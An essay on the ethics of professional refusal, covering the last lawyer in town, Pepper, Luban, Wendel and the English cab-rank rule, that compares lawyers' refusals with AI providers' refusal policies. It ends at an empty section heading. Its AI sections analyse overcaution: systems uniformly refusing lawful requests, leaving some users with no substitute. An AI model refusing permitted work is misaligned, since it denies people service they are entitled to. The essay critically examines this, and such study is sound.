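# When an AI provider's refusal acts as a veto: substitutes, the last lawyer in town and market concentration

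## Professional refusal and why other providers matter to it

A professional refusal is a decision by a lawyer, doctor or other trained expert not to provide a service that the law allows a person to have. Legal ethicists have debated such refusals for decades, since people often need a lawyer to use their legal rights and only licensed lawyers may practise. Lawyers in the United States are largely free to turn people away. A common excuse is that another lawyer will take the case. The excuse fails when all the other lawyers are absent or have refused, so that one more refusal leaves the client with nobody. Legal ethicists call this the problem of the last lawyer in town.

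A similar problem may arise with artificial intelligence. A few companies offer AI models that draft documents, write software and answer technical questions for very large numbers of people, and each company's system declines some requests. A provider here means any company that offers such a model, either to users directly or to businesses that build on it. When one provider's system declines a lawful request, the person may be delayed by a minute or a week, or may lose the service altogether. The refusal is a veto if the person cannot then get the service from anyone. Whether that happens depends mostly on the other providers.

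A professional's refusal causes difficulty only when the service is lawful. Warner (2021), in *The Role of Attorney Conscience*, contrasts a client who wants a contract for a hired assassin with a client who wants to use a tax loophole. A lawyer can decline the contract because the killing is illegal. The loophole is legal, so a lawyer who declines to help with it has only a moral objection.

### The lawyer's role

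Philosophers describe the lawyer's ordinary role with three principles, known together as the standard conception. Partisanship means that the lawyer pursues the client's interests as far as the law permits. Neutrality means that she does so whatever she thinks of the client's character or goals. Non-accountability means that other people should not hold her morally responsible for the client's goals or for the lawful methods she uses to pursue them. Rule 1.2(b) of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct is close to this last principle. Under it, representing a client does not amount to endorsing the client's views or activities. However, according to *Lawyers and Justice*, a review essay on a 1988 book by the philosopher David Luban, Luban holds lawyers morally accountable for their actions in a way that the standard conception denies.

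A lawyer can turn a client away at the start, which legal ethicists call client selection, or accept the client and later refuse to use a particular tactic. Wendel (2006), in *Institutional and Individual Justification in Legal Ethics*, gives an example of a tactic that many people would find distasteful. A man has admitted to his lawyer that he committed an armed robbery at two in the morning. The victim, probably confused by a blow to the head, testifies that it happened at midnight, when the man was playing poker with three respectable friends. A Michigan ethics opinion lets the lawyer call the friends as witnesses, since everything they will say is true. Refusing to call them would deprive the client of a defence that the law allows, in the middle of a prosecution. Turning him away at the start would do him much less harm, provided that another lawyer would take the case.

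Monroe Freedman, a prominent American writer on legal ethics, thought that the public may fairly ask a lawyer to justify her choice of client, but may not criticise her lawful tactics on moral grounds once she has accepted the client. Freedman stopped defending people accused of rape because he did not want to discredit truthful victims in the witness box. Wendel finds this division incoherent. He argues that if the lawyer's role requires her to set her moral opinions aside, it requires this before she accepts the client as well as after.

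American law nonetheless treats turning down a client differently from leaving one partway through. A lawyer need not take any particular client unless a court appoints her, and even then she may ask to be excused if she finds the client or cause repugnant enough. Once a lawsuit is under way, a court can order her to stay. The practical reason is that a client whose lawyer quits halfway must find someone to take over unfinished work, often against a deadline.

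### Pepper's objection and Luban's reply

The best-known case against lawyers who screen their clients' lawful plans by conscience is law professor Stephen Pepper's *The Lawyer's Amoral Ethical Role* (1986), which defends the standard conception on the grounds of individual autonomy, equality and diversity. Pepper argues, roughly, that law increases people's freedom by giving them ways of doing things, but that when law is complicated, people can use it only with a lawyer's help. A lawyer who refuses to help with a lawful plan because she thinks it immoral therefore takes back some of the freedom that the law had granted. If lawyers did this generally, the result would be rule by what Pepper called an "oligarchy of lawyers". Warner explains that such an oligarchy would be wrong because individual lawyers don't answer to the public in the ways that legislatures, courts and agencies do.

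Luban (1986) replied the same year, in *The Lysistratian Prerogative*, that people constantly prevent one another from doing lawful but bad things, with no legislature involved. Friends and relatives criticise, shun and shame the person who plans such a thing. Often that person expects them to object and drops the idea without seriously considering it. Luban saw no difference between these pressures and a lawyer's decision not to help with a scheme she finds nefarious, and he called both "private noncooperation". His title comes from Aristophanes' comedy *Lysistrata*, in which soldiers' wives refuse to sleep with their husbands until the men make peace.

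Wendel thinks the comparison with friends fails. Friends who disagree can part and find more agreeable company, and nobody has a right to another person's friendship. A client, however, comes to a lawyer for something the law already entitles him to. Wendel argues that a lawyer who denies it because of a private moral view unfairly coerces the client if he has "no viable exit option". He concedes that clients and lawyers are rarely literally stuck with each other, but he regards their relationship as closer to citizenship than to friendship.

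Much of this dispute depends on whether the client can go elsewhere, which neither Pepper's principle nor Luban's analogy can determine. A lawyer who declines a case does not rule over the client if another lawyer accepts it. Pepper's own worry about client selection was conditional: he found it "troubling if it leads to foreclosure of a person's access to the law." Luban's position is strongest when the client can find another lawyer. If every lawyer refuses, the client's plan stops as surely as if a statute had forbidden it. *Lysistrata* is an awkward model for Luban here because the wives succeed by refusing together.

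Wendel looked for evidence that lawyers' refusals coincide, as the usual arguments for requiring lawyers to take unpopular clients assume, and found little. Lawyers' moral objections differ. He mentions a public defender who would not build a practice around representing police officers, and a committed Roman Catholic who would not help a minor obtain a court order permitting an abortion. His own students ruled out representing tobacco companies, polluters and companies that break unions, all of which hire elite lawyers without difficulty. A defendant in the Oklahoma City bombing found highly competent counsel, and so did the Grand Dragon of the Texas Ku Klux Klan. The main exception in his account is the American South in the 1950s and 1960s, where nearly all white lawyers refused to represent civil rights plaintiffs.

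Wendel calls this evidence anecdotal. Notorious defendants and large companies are also the clients lawyers are most likely to want, for the publicity or the fees, so the list is little help in judging whether an obscure person with an unpopular problem and no money could find a lawyer. Wendel himself regards inability to pay as the real scandal in access to lawyers. He also denies that the number of willing lawyers settles the moral question, which is part of the debate over the last lawyer's duty.

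Lawyers may refuse the same client for reasons other than conscience. Brody and Rulli (2026) argue that agreements between the White House and major law firms violate Model Rule 5.6(b), which they read as broadly protecting lawyers' independence and access to counsel. They want the American Bar Association to state explicitly that lawyers must reject adverse government control over which clients and cases they accept. Their concern is reasonable and matters when counting substitutes, because differences of opinion among lawyers protect clients much less if one outside party can influence case selection at many firms.

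### What counts as a substitute

"Another lawyer will take it" is a claim about a substitute, and it is easy to make too quickly. Another provider is a substitute only if it meets four conditions:

- it exists;
- it can do the requested work well enough;
- it is willing to do it;
- the person can reach it in time and at a bearable cost.

A lawyer can fail any one of these while meeting the rest. Wendel's discussion of specialisation suggests that a town may have several lawyers but none who handles the matter a client brings. For example, a good divorce lawyer is no help to a company with a complicated securities deal. A lawyer may also be unwilling for reasons unrelated to the case. At the conference where Wendel presented his article, Ralph Temple described looking for a lawyer to sue the police, on behalf of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), for breaking up a lawful demonstration.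 He telephoned an expert in police cases, who declined because the ACLU also represents Nazis.

Cost is the condition people most often overlook. A client who must look for another lawyer spends time and money on the search, and refusals can also raise the fee the client eventually pays. Warner notes that if many lawyers restrict what they will do, those who will do anything lawful may be able to charge a premium. Rich clients would pay it, but poorer clients might not be able to afford a willing lawyer.

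Refusals can be sorted by their effect on the person, using the four conditions. A refusal is an inconvenience when a substitute is close at hand and the person loses only some effort. Wendel presumes that South African Airways, then owned by the apartheid government, had little trouble hiring another firm after the Washington firm Covington & Burling stopped acting for it. A refusal causes delay when a substitute exists but takes time to reach, and the person is worse off for the wait. Another participant at the conference recalled that public defenders in Suffolk County, Massachusetts, had stopped accepting cases because of poor funding, which raised problems with defendants' right to a speedy trial. A refusal is a veto when no substitute meets all four conditions.

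A refusal can amount to a veto if it causes enough delay. If a business misses a filing date by a week, even the best lawyer in the country may be unable to help. A minor who needs a court's permission for an abortion also faces a deadline, because the pregnancy is advancing. The effect of a refusal also depends on who is refused. A large company turned down by one firm calls another that afternoon, while somebody who has no savings or doesn't know whom to call may give up. The refusing lawyer usually doesn't see these effects and has to guess at them.

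Courts sometimes supply a substitute when the market does not. Warner discusses the law firm King & Spalding's withdrawal from the defence of the Defense of Marriage Act, the federal law that defined marriage as between a man and a woman. He admits that another firm may or may not step in when one drops an unpopular client, but adds that the Supreme Court appoints counsel or invites an outside brief when a party there has no lawyer. That safeguard covers litigation in only one court, not the much larger amount of legal work that never reaches a judge, and it has no obvious counterpart for AI services.

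### When the refuser is an AI model

An AI provider's refusal policy is the set of rules, training and filters that determine which requests its system declines. Most refusals are more like a lawyer refusing to use a tactic than a lawyer refusing to take a client. The person keeps the account and can still use the system for other things, but one request fails, perhaps in the middle of a long job. Closing someone's account is more like turning away a client.

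The larger difference from the legal profession is that a single AI provider's refusals are uniform. Suppose a city has a thousand lawyers and fifty of them would decline a particular lawful case. Most people with such a case will never meet one of the fifty, and those who do can try another lawyer. If everyone in the city instead relies on one AI provider whose policy excludes the same kind of request, everyone who makes that request is refused, and anyone who tries again is asking the same system.

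This overstates the matter a little. A model's answers vary somewhat between attempts and with the wording of the question, so a user who keeps trying may get an answer. Providers also often apply different settings to different products or let business customers adjust some of them. But this variation is a poor substitute for the variety among lawyers, because it comes from chance and configuration around a single policy. When fifty lawyers out of a thousand decline a case, the other 950 have made up their own minds.

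Wendel observes that lawyers reasoning in good faith will sometimes disagree about what the law allows, so even a lawyer who means to reject only unlawful claims may turn away a client with a valid one. That client then has to look for another lawyer, whereas a similar error in an AI provider's refusal policy affects every user who makes the request until the provider corrects it.

A person refused by one AI system must therefore look to another company for a substitute, and there are far fewer such companies than there are lawyers in any large city. Counting products can overstate the choice, because many applications run on another company's model, and a user who switches applications may be sending the request to the same provider. Wendel's observation that consciences point in different directions is also reassuring only if there are many separate consciences. With a handful of providers,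 a refused user's chance of finding help elsewhere depends heavily on how far their refusal policies overlap, which researchers can measure.

Pepper's argument does not apply unchanged to AI. It relies on the idea that people need lawyers to get access to the law, and lawyers have a legal monopoly on practising it. AI providers have no such monopoly over most of what their systems do. If a human expert, a textbook or a competent friend can provide what a model will not, in time and at a bearable cost, the refusal was not a veto. For some work, though, there may be no human replacement that an ordinary person could afford, particularly where the model does in minutes what would take an expert weeks.

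Two kinds of supplier therefore need separate attention. Frontier providers are companies whose models are among the most capable at a given time, and perhaps only another frontier provider can do the hardest tasks well enough when one refuses. Developers of open-weight models publish their models' parameters, the numerical values that training produces, so others can run and alter the models without asking the developer to approve each request.

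## Must the last available lawyer take the case?

A lawyer who turns away a lawful case usually counts on another lawyer to take it. Her reasoning has four steps:

1. People are entitled to legal help with lawful plans.
2. One lawyer's refusal harms that entitlement only if nobody else will help.
3. Somebody else usually will.
4. So a lawyer may usually refuse.

Step 2 is a familiar claim in legal ethics. According to *The Profession and Public Interest*, a lawyer who refuses to assist morally dubious conduct does not necessarily compromise anyone's rights, "unless the lawyer is the last in town".

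If nobody else will help, the refusal harms the client's entitlement, and the reasoning no longer shows that the lawyer may refuse. But showing that she must accept would take a further claim, either that the harm to the client outweighs her reasons for refusing or that her role gives her no right to weigh the two. Most of the disagreement about the last lawyer concerns this claim.

Step 1 also leaves open who owes people legal help. It could be the state, the legal profession as a body, or each individual lawyer, and only a claim against individual lawyers would directly oblige the last one. American law gives people very few such claims. Wendel (2022), in *Lawyer Shaming*, points out that the constitutional right to counsel covers only criminal defence, and that even there no particular lawyer has a matching duty. Somebody who needs help with a lease or a licence has no enforceable claim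 on any lawyer. The entitlement in step 1 is therefore mostly a moral one, that people ought to be able to find a lawyer when the law offers them something they can obtain only through one.

Collett's *The Common Good and the Duty to Represent* (1999) asks whether a lawyer may morally turn down a client whose objective is legal but immoral, if she reasonably believes that he will not find another lawyer. This excludes the lawyer who defends a murderer at trial. She may loathe him, but his objective, a fair trial, is not immoral. In Collett's case the lawyer objects to what she would help to bring about. An earlier article by Collett is Wendel's source for the Catholic lawyer who would not help a minor get a court order permitting an abortion. If that lawyer believes that helping would make her a party to a killing, the absence of other lawyers doesn't make it any less of a killing. It only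 makes the refusal worse for the minor. Anyone who wants to oblige the last lawyer has to explain why the effect on the minor should matter more than the lawyer's belief.

### The duty to rescue

Several scholars would let lawyers choose their clients on moral grounds unless a refusal would leave the client without help. Wendel lists Deborah Rhode, Charles Fried, Roger Cramton and Thomas Morgan among them. The compromise is attractive because nearly every lawyer keeps her freedom nearly all the time, and clients don't lose access to the law altogether.

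*Subjective Feeling or Objective Standard?* (Kubota, 2022) summarises a reason for such a duty offered by Charles Wolfram, another scholar of legal ethics. Wolfram compared the lawyer with a person who comes across somebody in danger. Morality may require her to help, depending on the circumstances, even if the law does not. The circumstances he listed for lawyers were the lawyer's competence, the financial and social pressures on her, her family's demands, the possible harm to her and to the public, and how badly the client needs help. The duty arises only if the client faces severe harm without a lawyer, and the harm must be greater still if the lawyer finds the client repugnant. On this test, the last lawyer in town should probably defend a detestable man who faces prison, but she could turn him away if he wanted to sue a neighbour over a fence.

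The comparison with rescue also explains why the absence of others matters. If five strong swimmers see a child struggling in a lake, any one of them can save her, and once one does, the other four may stay on the shore. If four walk away, the fifth no longer has the excuse that someone else could save her. But a rescuer seldom thinks that the rescue itself will hurt someone, whereas the lawyer in Collett's question thinks that helping the client will. Wolfram allows for this by counting harm to the public, so the duty he describes is a matter of degree, and a sufficiently harmful plan could outweigh it.

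Murray Schwartz, who discussed the last lawyer in a 1983 article, also favoured weighing the lawyer's objection against the importance of the legal right at stake. In an example of his that Wendel retells, an expert machinist refuses to work for a manufacturer of cheap, inaccurate handguns that people mostly use for violent crime. Schwartz thought a lawyer could likewise refuse to represent the manufacturer in a civil matter, though he conceded that there may be value in everyone, including companies, having a lawyer.

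### Does it matter who is last?

Wendel thinks counting the remaining lawyers misses what is wrong with refusing a case. He starts from John Rawls's distinction between justifying a practice and justifying an action within it. A baseball player may argue that the game would be better if every batter had four strikes, but he can't sensibly ask for a fourth strike for himself while everyone else plays by the usual rules. Likewise, people may argue that the legal system is unjust and should change, but a lawyer who has joined it should not decide case by case, based on her own moral views, who gets to use it.

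The legal philosopher Joseph Raz distinguishes first-order reasons, the ordinary considerations for or against an action, from second-order reasons, which are reasons not to act on some of those considerations. The harm a client's plan will do is a first-order reason. Citizens disagree deeply about morality, and in Wendel's view law exists to let them live together by settling such disputes provisionally, through procedures that treat everyone fairly. That settlement gives lawyers a second-order reason not to act on their own moral judgments, so ordinary moral reasons should play very little part in choosing clients.

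For Wendel, therefore, the first lawyer to refuse on moral grounds does the same kind of wrong as the last, because both show disrespect for the law whether or not the client eventually finds help. He does not object to a professional rule that obliges the last lawyer to act, since such a rule is meant to produce good results, but he denies that it captures the ethics of refusing.

W. William Hodes gave lawyers much more freedom in a 2000 essay on the moral autonomy of the second-to-last lawyer in town. Wendel cites the essay to support the point that a lawyer's place in the queue doesn't settle the ethical question, and quotes Hodes as holding that American lawyers have almost unlimited discretion over which clients to accept. Hodes concluded from this discretion that critics may properly praise or condemn lawyers for their choices. On his view, a lawyer who accepts the tobacco company can't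 claim that her role compelled her to. By the same logic, a lawyer who turns down a desperate client should expect to have to justify that choice too.

Wendel's position conflicts with his reply to Luban, where he holds that a refusal coerces a client who has "no viable exit option". If coercion depends on having no alternative, the last lawyer coerces a client whom the first lawyer merely inconveniences, and the number of lawyers matters after all. The two arguments are consistent only if they describe separate wrongs. Any refusal on moral grounds would then show some disrespect for the law, and a refusal that leaves the client with nobody would also coerce him. This is more plausible than treating all refusals alike, and it gives the last lawyer a stronger duty than her colleagues, who still have some duty.

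Even in 2006, Wendel wanted the profession to have a place for lawyers devoted to a cause. He discussed Judith Nathanson, a Massachusetts lawyer who represented only women in divorces. In 1997 a state agency found that by excluding men she had violated a law against discrimination in places of public accommodation. Wendel thought decent professional rules might need to allow some specialisation of this kind. It would do little harm in a large city, but in a small town every suitable lawyer could have an acceptable specialism that excluded the same client. He would then be left without a suitable lawyer, although nobody had wronged him even by Wendel's standards.

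By 2022 Wendel had moderated his view. He now called the reasons that come with the lawyer's role "weighty, but not conclusive", whereas he had earlier thought they mostly excluded ordinary moral reasons. He also argued that a lawyer who justifiably acts for a bad client may still have cause for regret, guilt or even shame. So a lawyer who takes a case because nobody else will take it doesn't have to pretend to be at ease with it. And because the role's reasons are not conclusive, a cause could in principle be so bad that even the last available lawyer may decline it.

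### Choosing between clients

William Simon, a legal ethicist at Columbia, starts from the shortage of lawyers' time. In a 1988 article that Wendel quotes, he observed that "most people are unable to enforce most of their rights most of the time." Lawyers cannot avoid deciding whose rights get enforced, so Simon wanted them to compare a prospective client's claims with those of other people they could serve, on the basis of legal merit and justice rather than personal taste.

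The only lawyer in a poor county is the last lawyer for everybody who lives there. If she spends forty hours on the repugnant client's case, she can't give those hours to a family facing eviction. The four-step argument leaves that family out because it concerns only the person who is asking for help. On Simon's view, the last lawyer might refuse because somebody else needs her more, which is a much better reason than distaste.

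Wendel replies that a lawyer who selects by merit will sometimes turn away a sound claim, since lawyers disagree in good faith about the law. He also doubts that individual practitioners are the right people to ration a public good. He compares them with doctors in a state health system that can afford either prenatal care or heart transplants, but not both. If the state chooses prenatal care because it does more good overall, the plan fails if each doctor makes an exception for the transplant patient in front of her.

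The comparison is weaker than Wendel suggests. A health system of that kind has a plan for allocating care, which doctors could undermine, but outside criminal defence nobody plans who gets an American lawyer. By Wendel's own account, wealth mostly determines that, so a lawyer who declines to compare clients on merit leaves the choice to depend on which clients can pay.

Simon returned to the dispute in *Authoritarian Legal Ethics* (2012), a review of a later book by Wendel. He argues that neither lawyers nor their regulators know enough about the indirect effects of lawyers' ethical decisions to base decisions on them. He thinks lawyers should look to the direct consequences of what they do and try to achieve justice in the particular case, on grounds they can defend by legal authority and public values. Simon was discussing whether lawyers may ever break legal rules, but the point applies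 to client selection too. A lawyer who says that someone else will take the case is guessing how other people will behave. The rule that only the last lawyer must act also depends on a guess, because she first has to know that she is last.

### Three lawyers in one county

In a hypothetical county, three lawyers handle housing disputes: Ames, Boyd and Castro. A man who has served a prison sentence for abusing a child receives notice that the housing authority is ending his tenancy, and he has 21 days to appeal. He has a respectable legal argument and can pay an ordinary fee, but no lawyer from outside the county will travel there for that amount.

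He calls Ames on the first day. She could do the work, but she finds him abhorrent and declines, thinking that Boyd and Castro both take housing cases. Boyd returns his call on the eighth day. He also finds the man abhorrent and declines, thinking that Castro is still available. Castro sees the man on the fifteenth day and also declines, assuming that he can go to Ames or Boyd. The man now has six days left and nobody to ask.

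All three lawyers followed the four steps, and none meant to deprive the man of his appeal. Their mistake was in step 3. Ames and Boyd were right that another capable lawyer was nearby, but a capable lawyer is a substitute only if she is willing to take the case, and neither of them asked. Ames should have treated her own revulsion as evidence of how the others would react, since they could easily feel the same about this client.

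Castro was the last lawyer in town but didn't know it. The man had good reason not to tell her, since a lawyer who hears that two colleagues have already refused may wonder what they found. Ames couldn't call Castro to discuss him, because lawyers owe confidentiality even to people they turn away. So a duty that applies only when a lawyer knows she is last may rarely apply. Similarly, a company that runs an AI model ordinarily can't tell whether a user has already tried its competitors unless the user mentions it.

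Another oddity appears if the man calls the lawyers in reverse order, so that Castro refuses first and Ames is last. Both women have the same objections and competence as before, but the duty has moved from Castro to Ames because of the order of his calls. Defenders of the duty can answer that rescue is often like this, and that whoever happens to be at the lake has to go into the water. That answer is good enough when the others are absent by chance, but in the original order Ames was present and chose to pass the burden to a colleague who minded it just as much.

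A rule that binds only the last lawyer would also reward Ames for refusing quickly. If all three lawyers understand the rule and want to avoid the man, each should try to refuse before the others do, and whoever responds last will have to take the case. Norman Spaulding, whose argument Wendel mentions, objects that the distinction between the last lawyer and earlier ones ignores the burden on a client who has to keep looking. Even if Castro knows the facts and accepts the case, the man has lost two of his three weeks.

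### A duty of the whole profession

The county case suggests that the duty belongs to the three lawyers together. The American Bar Association (ABA) took roughly this position in Canon 2 of its earlier Code of Professional Responsibility, which said a lawyer should help the profession fulfil its duty to make legal counsel available. Marks (1976), in *A Lawyer's Duty to Take All Comers*, objected that the canon assigns the duty to the profession and to nobody in particular. An individual lawyer doesn't even have to answer for failing to assist. Under the canon, the profession has failed the man in the county even though Ames, Boyd and Castro have each behaved properly.

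Marks wanted each lawyer to have an explicit duty to take any matter within her competence. Part of his reason was that people who know a lawyer will act for them have more power in their dealings with landlords, employers and officials, even if they never call her. Such a rule would go well beyond a duty on the last available lawyer, because it would bind the first lawyer a person asks. Marks also doubted that a lawyer should be free to turn a matter down over its price.

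The idea of the last lawyer does not cover the many "who do not come", as the full title of Marks's article calls them, because nobody refuses a person who never asks. Marks cited research suggesting that cost was not necessarily the main reason why people went without lawyers. Many did not connect their most serious problems with the law. Similarly, if the man in the county gave up after speaking to Ames, he would have no lawyer, though the other two had never turned him away.

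Sullivan, in *Private Practice* (2005), asks whether refusing a repugnant client is a purely private decision or has a public side. He starts from the view that the legal profession exists to serve public purposes, chiefly to represent people who lack legal training and to promote justice. Lawyers' income and satisfaction are secondary, although he grants that lawyers are "neither monks nor machines". If this starting point is right, a refusal by the last available lawyer is hard to regard as wholly private. The state stops untrained people from practising law partly so that the public will have competent representation. When every licensed lawyer declines, the restriction leaves the client without representation, since it also bars a willing neighbour from providing it.

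A shared duty still needs some way of deciding who acts. Kubota quotes a suggestion by Robert Gordon that the profession might keep a rotating pool of lawyers of last resort for cases nobody else will take. In the county, Ames, Boyd and Castro would take turns. The man would need to call only the pool's organiser, who would know who had refused him and whose turn it was. No lawyer could escape the duty by refusing early. The scheme might still fail in so small a place, for example if Boyd already represented the housing authority and Castro was ill, but it would answer most of the objections to a duty that depends on the order in which he calls the lawyers.

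### Court appointment and Rule 6.2

American courts already assign lawyers in some cases, but only when a person has a matter before a court with the power to appoint. The judge chooses a lawyer, generally from a list of those who have agreed to accept appointments. Under Model Rule 6.2, a lawyer should not try to avoid the appointment without good cause. The rule gives three examples of good cause: the work would probably break the law or the professional rules, it would impose an unreasonable financial burden on her, or she finds the client or cause so repugnant that her feelings would probably damage the relationship or her ability to do the job. If she asks to be excused, the court decides.

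The exception for repugnance is narrow. Wendel cites a treatise by Geoffrey Hazard and the same William Hodes, according to which it applies only when the lawyer's disapproval amounts to revulsion strong enough to threaten the quality of her work. In most cases, as Wendel puts it, she has to hold her nose and get on with it.

Kubota would remove the word "repugnant" from the rules. She argues that a test based on the lawyer's feelings is arbitrary and self-justifying, while an objective test implies that some people are unfit for any lawyer to represent. She does not want to force lawyers to act against their will, but she thinks the rules on conflicts of interest and incapacity already cover any lawyer who cannot do the work.

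Her criticism is strongest when a client has few lawyers to choose from. The more widely people detest a client, the more lawyers can honestly say that their feelings would get in the way, so the exception is easiest to use in the cases where courts most need to appoint lawyers. The exception has a sensible purpose, since a lawyer who can barely stay in the room with her client may defend him badly. But that reason is much weaker if no replacement is available, because excusing her then leaves him with no lawyer.

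Under the official comment on Rule 6.2, every lawyer has a responsibility to help provide free legal service, which she can meet by accepting a fair share of unpopular matters and of poor or unpopular clients. This responsibility is closer than the last lawyer's duty to what went wrong in the county, because it concerns a lawyer's conduct over many years and doesn't depend on who else is available on a given day. If Ames had taken no unpopular client in twenty years, she could hardly excuse herself by pointing to Castro. But the comment sets no number, and comments only guide the reading of the rules, so a disciplinary body could not punish Ames for falling short. A lawyer who had plainly done her fair share could also still turn this man away.

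Appointment would probably not help him, because his dispute is with a housing authority and a judge ordinarily couldn't assign him a lawyer for that. If the state had charged him with a serious crime and he couldn't afford a lawyer, a judge could have appointed Ames on the first day.

### The cab-rank rule

Under the cab-rank rule in England and Wales, the first barrister asked must accept a suitable case, as a taxi at the head of a queue takes the next passenger. The rule applies to barristers, who specialise in court advocacy, but not to solicitors, who do most other legal work and have traditionally brought clients to barristers. New Zealand extends the rule to all lawyers.

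Thomas Erskine, who represented the radical writer Thomas Paine on a charge of seditious libel, was the best-known defender of the cab-rank rule, which requires barristers to take whoever comes. He thought English liberty would end once advocates could choose whether to stand between the Crown and an accused person. In *Rondel v Worsley* (1967), the House of Lords gave a more practical reason for the rule: no reasonable person will think less of a barrister for her clients if she has to accept them. If barristers could choose, those who accepted a hated client might suffer for it, and the client might struggle to find a good advocate.

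Wendel doubts that the public blames lawyers in this way. Surveys in the United States find complaints about greed, aggression, dishonesty and frivolous lawsuits, but little sign that people hold lawyers responsible for their clients' sins. His doubt is reasonable, but the surveys cover lawyers in general. They can't show what happens to the reputation that matters here, that of the one lawyer in a small town who agrees to act for a man everybody there despises.

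The rule has another advantage that doesn't depend on reputations. A barrister doesn't need to know how many of her colleagues are willing to take the case, because her duty is the same whether there are fifty or none. She cannot refuse in the hope that someone else will accept, so the client doesn't spend weeks finding out that everyone has refused. In the county, the rule would have required Ames to accept the man on the first day.

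However, the exceptions are considerable. A barrister may refuse work if it is beyond her competence, it creates a conflict of interest, the client can't pay, or she has no time. These exceptions are reasonable, but a barrister who dislikes a client can also use them as a pretext, because outsiders can rarely check whether, for example, she is too busy.

According to Wendel, observers widely think that barristers break the rule more often than they follow it. The most specific evidence he cites is a 1983 study by John Flood of barristers' clerks, who manage barristers' work and negotiate with the solicitors who bring it. Flood described clerks steering cases towards particular barristers to help their careers, and agreeing with solicitors which barrister would suit a given case. He concluded that this sifting "effectively nullifies the impact" of the rule.

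Flood's study is more than forty years old, so it is weak evidence of how barristers behave now. It describes clerks sorting cases for reasons of career and convenience, not barristers rejecting clients on moral grounds, and it doesn't show that unpopular clients went without an advocate. It does show that a duty to accept whoever comes next is easy to get around when a clerk decides who comes next.

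The cab-rank rule may do some good even though barristers often evade it. A barrister who can't openly refuse a case on moral grounds has to find another reason, and sometimes she won't have one. If she accepts, she can truthfully tell her neighbours that the rule left her no choice. Gordon admits that evasion is widespread but still regards the rule as a vital aspiration and would like American lawyers to adopt something similar. Wendel thinks American lawyers already have a cab-rank principle, which he finds in Rule 1.2(b) and in the narrowness of the repugnance exceptions. In his view, it should influence how lawyers read the rules, although it doesn't oblige anyone to take a case.

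Neither the English rule nor Wendel's principle deals with price. If the man in the county had no money, Ames could have turned him away on the first day even under the cab-rank rule, and so could Boyd and Castro.

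## The argument that someone else will do it anyway

In the county with three housing lawyers, Ames turned the man away because she thought that Boyd or Castro would help him. The same belief could have persuaded her to take the case. If one of them was going to represent him anyway, her refusal would make no difference to whether he kept his home, and she might as well earn the fee. The fact that others will serve therefore supports two arguments:

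- **Refusing is harmless.** Someone else will provide the service, so the client loses nothing when I decline.
- **Refusing is pointless.** Someone else will provide the service, so whatever I object to will happen even if I decline.

The harmlessness argument implies that a lawyer may refuse a client, while the pointlessness argument is a reason for her to accept him. The two are compatible because a refusal can be both harmless and pointless. But a lawyer who says that her refusal did the client no harm can't also take credit for stopping him.

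Anyone who refuses on moral grounds faces a dilemma. If someone else will provide the same help, the refusal harms nobody but doesn't prevent the act. If nobody else will, the refusal prevents the act, and the refuser has decided alone whether another person can do something lawful, like the last lawyer in town who turns away a client.

Most refusals fall somewhere in between. Suppose a hundred people ask an AI provider for help with a lawful plan that its staff consider harmful. The provider refuses them all, and ninety find help elsewhere. For the other ten, the refusal both prevents the plan and denies them a lawful service. These may be the wrong people to stop, because a determined person with a nasty purpose will probably try several systems, while someone with a good reason and little confidence may give up after one refusal. A refusal can then do harm while preventing very little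 of what the provider was worried about.

The dilemma assumes that the only purpose of refusing is to prevent something. Several replies to the pointlessness argument reject that assumption, and others deny that one person's refusal is as ineffective as it looks.

### Glover's bandits

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the pointlessness argument in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He observed that most of us are reluctant to take it very seriously in particular cases. Yet it is hard to refute, especially for someone who judges acts mainly or wholly by their consequences, because such a person seems to have nothing to object to if the outcome is the same either way.

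Glover treated "someone else will" as one of several arguments that a single act is insignificant. He answered a related argument, that my contribution is too small to matter, with a story about bandits. A hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each eats one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred baked beans. Some of them have moral doubts before the next raid, so this time each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. Nobody can notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit concludes that he has harmed nobody, although the villagers are as hungry as before.

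Glover's Principle of Divisibility rules out that conclusion when harm builds up by degrees. Each bandit is responsible for his share of the harm, a hundredth of every villager's hunger, even if nobody could detect that share. The principle doesn't cover all-or-nothing outcomes such as an election, where one more vote for a candidate who already has a majority adds nothing to the victory.

It also doesn't quite answer "someone else will". If another bandit will eat any bean I leave in the bowl, my restraint saves the villager none of his lunch, rather than a hundredth of it.

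The argument could also do harm if everybody believed it. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of course notes on the essay, describes the worry that people would use it to rationalise terrible behaviour, and the proposed solution of keeping the idea "esoteric", known only to a few. This defence is uncomfortable because it concedes that the argument does damage once it becomes common. The college's earlier notes, *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019), object that someone who cares about fairness thinks acting unfairly is bad even when it burdens nobody. This is a good reply to a person who profits from other people's restraint while showing none herself, but a weaker one where nobody is showing restraint.

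### Integrity and complicity

Bernard Williams's example of George the chemist, from his 1973 critique of utilitarianism, presents the pointlessness argument in a tempting form. George has a doctorate, poor health, a young family and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such research, but the colleague replies that the laboratory won't close if he declines, and that the post will go to another man who has no scruples and will probably pursue the work with more zeal.

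If only consequences count, George should obviously accept, because his family would be better off and the weapons research would go more slowly. Williams disagreed. He thought that each person is specially responsible for his own actions, rather than other people's, and that a theory attacks George's integrity if it requires him to drop his deepest commitments whenever doing so would have better consequences.

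The example shows that George can have a reason to refuse even though his refusal prevents nothing. It doesn't show that this reason always outweighs others, and Williams did not claim that it did. Integrity is also a poor guide to what other people are owed, since a bigot may be as deeply committed as George is. And George's refusal doesn't deprive anyone of something they are entitled to, whereas a lawyer's or an AI provider's refusal may.

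Williams's argument fits companies badly in any case. An engineer who declines to build a weapon is in George's position, but it is much less clear that a corporation has deep commitments of the kind Williams meant. Its refusal policy may reflect its founders' convictions, its lawyers' advice and its commercial interests.

Avoiding complicity is a reason to refuse that depends less on the refuser's inner life. A getaway driver shares responsibility for a robbery because he took part in it, even if the robbers had a second driver on call. Likewise, a gunman who kills someone is responsible for the death even if a second gunman would otherwise have killed the same person.

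This reply works only if the act is wrong in the first place and the helper knows enough about it. Lawyers deny complicity in their clients' lawful aims because they hold that representation isn't endorsement. An AI provider usually knows less than a lawyer, because a request for help with a chemical process or a piece of network software may come from a student, an engineer or a criminal. If the purpose is clearly wrongful, the provider can't excuse its help by saying that a competitor would have given it, but if the purpose is unclear, complicity gives little guidance.

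### Acts that matter only together

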